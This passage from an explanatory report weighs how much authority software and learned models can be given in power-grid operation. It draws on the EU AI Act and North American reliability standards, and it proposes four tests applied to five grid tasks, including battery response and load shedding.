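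Most uses of learned models in grid operation leave the decision to people. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a brochure from an international association of power engineers, lists forecasting, maintenance planning and decision support as uses. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US energy department is funding AI to manage grid operations and support control-room staff in real time. The World Economic Forum's *How AI and power systems are rewriting each other's rules* (2026) goes further and describes AI as entering the "operating core" of power systems. Its examples are buildings, facilities and batteries that manage their own energy, a much smaller step than giving a model control of a national grid. One of its two writers works for Accenture, a consultancy that sells services to utilities.

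### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. Providers must manage the risks, build in logging and design the system so that people can oversee it and override or stop it. The Act does not require a person to approve each action, but overseers must be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Having engineers approve proposals by habit would therefore be a poor way to comply.

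Much grid software may fall outside these duties. The Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, such as a governor's droop rule. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A learned controller that switches reactors to prevent dangerous voltages fits that description better than an optimiser that chooses the cheapest units.

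The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the date for grid companies depends on that amendment.

North American reliability standards assign duties to companies and their staff. They require certified people in real-time control positions and an assessment of the transmission grid's condition at least every 30 minutes. The standards allow software to act without approval, as ERCOT's dispatch does, but the company remains responsible for the result.

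The International Energy Agency's *Modernising Grids in the Age of Electricity* (2026) gives non-binding advice. *Smarter controls could make room for 330 GW on existing power grids* (Nordqvist, 2026) states that AI can assist with forecasting, inspections and simulations, while people remain responsible for security and must be able to intervene. The agency also treats monitoring and reliable data as the foundation for more advanced tools. People cannot realistically intervene during an action that is over in a second, so for fast controls the ability to intervene has to mean the ability to change settings or switch the function off.

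### Four tests for a task

A system operator could decide how much authority to give software by asking four questions about each task:

- **Time available:** can an engineer understand the situation and respond before the harm occurs?
- **Reversibility:** can someone undo a wrong action quickly and cheaply?
- **Worst error:** how much could go wrong before anyone stopped it, including the same error at many plants?
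- **Fallback:** what takes over if the software fails, and has anyone tested it recently?

The table applies them to five tasks. The last column is a judgement, and a particular grid may need a different one.

| Task | Time | Reversible | Worst error | Fallback | Authority for software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery frequency response | Under a second | Yes | Many batteries respond wrongly together | Other reserves, then load shedding | Acts and reports |
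| Reactor switching | Seconds to a minute | Yes | Dangerous voltage in one region | Voltage control at power stations | Acts and reports, within fixed thresholds |
| Routine battery dispatch | Minutes | Mostly | Hundreds of megawatts in the wrong direction | Frequency response, then engineers | Acts within limits that engineers set |
| Starting a gas power station | Hours | At a cost | A shortage later in the day | Another station, if time remains | Proposes and waits |
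| Planned disconnection of customers | Minutes to hours | Power returns, but harm may remain | A city without power | Automatic load shedding | Advises |

Automation does not always need human approval, even when its worst error would be severe. Load-shedding relays disconnect thousands of homes automatically because waiting for an operator could black out the whole grid. When time is short and an error would be severe, the best choice is a simple device with fixed settings that engineers have tested thoroughly. A learned model would be hard to justify in these cases unless it could do something essential that a simpler device could not.

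Before giving software authority over a task, a system operator can run it alongside the engineers and compare its choices with theirs. That will reveal common errors, but rare ones take much longer to rule out. Even if conditions never changed, the operator would need about three years without a serious error to be 95 per cent confident that such errors happen less than once a year on average. Even after a successful trial, the operator therefore needs a working fallback for when the software fails. In Britain that fallback is still partly the telephone, so NESO would need a better one before it let an optimiser dispatch batteries without approval.
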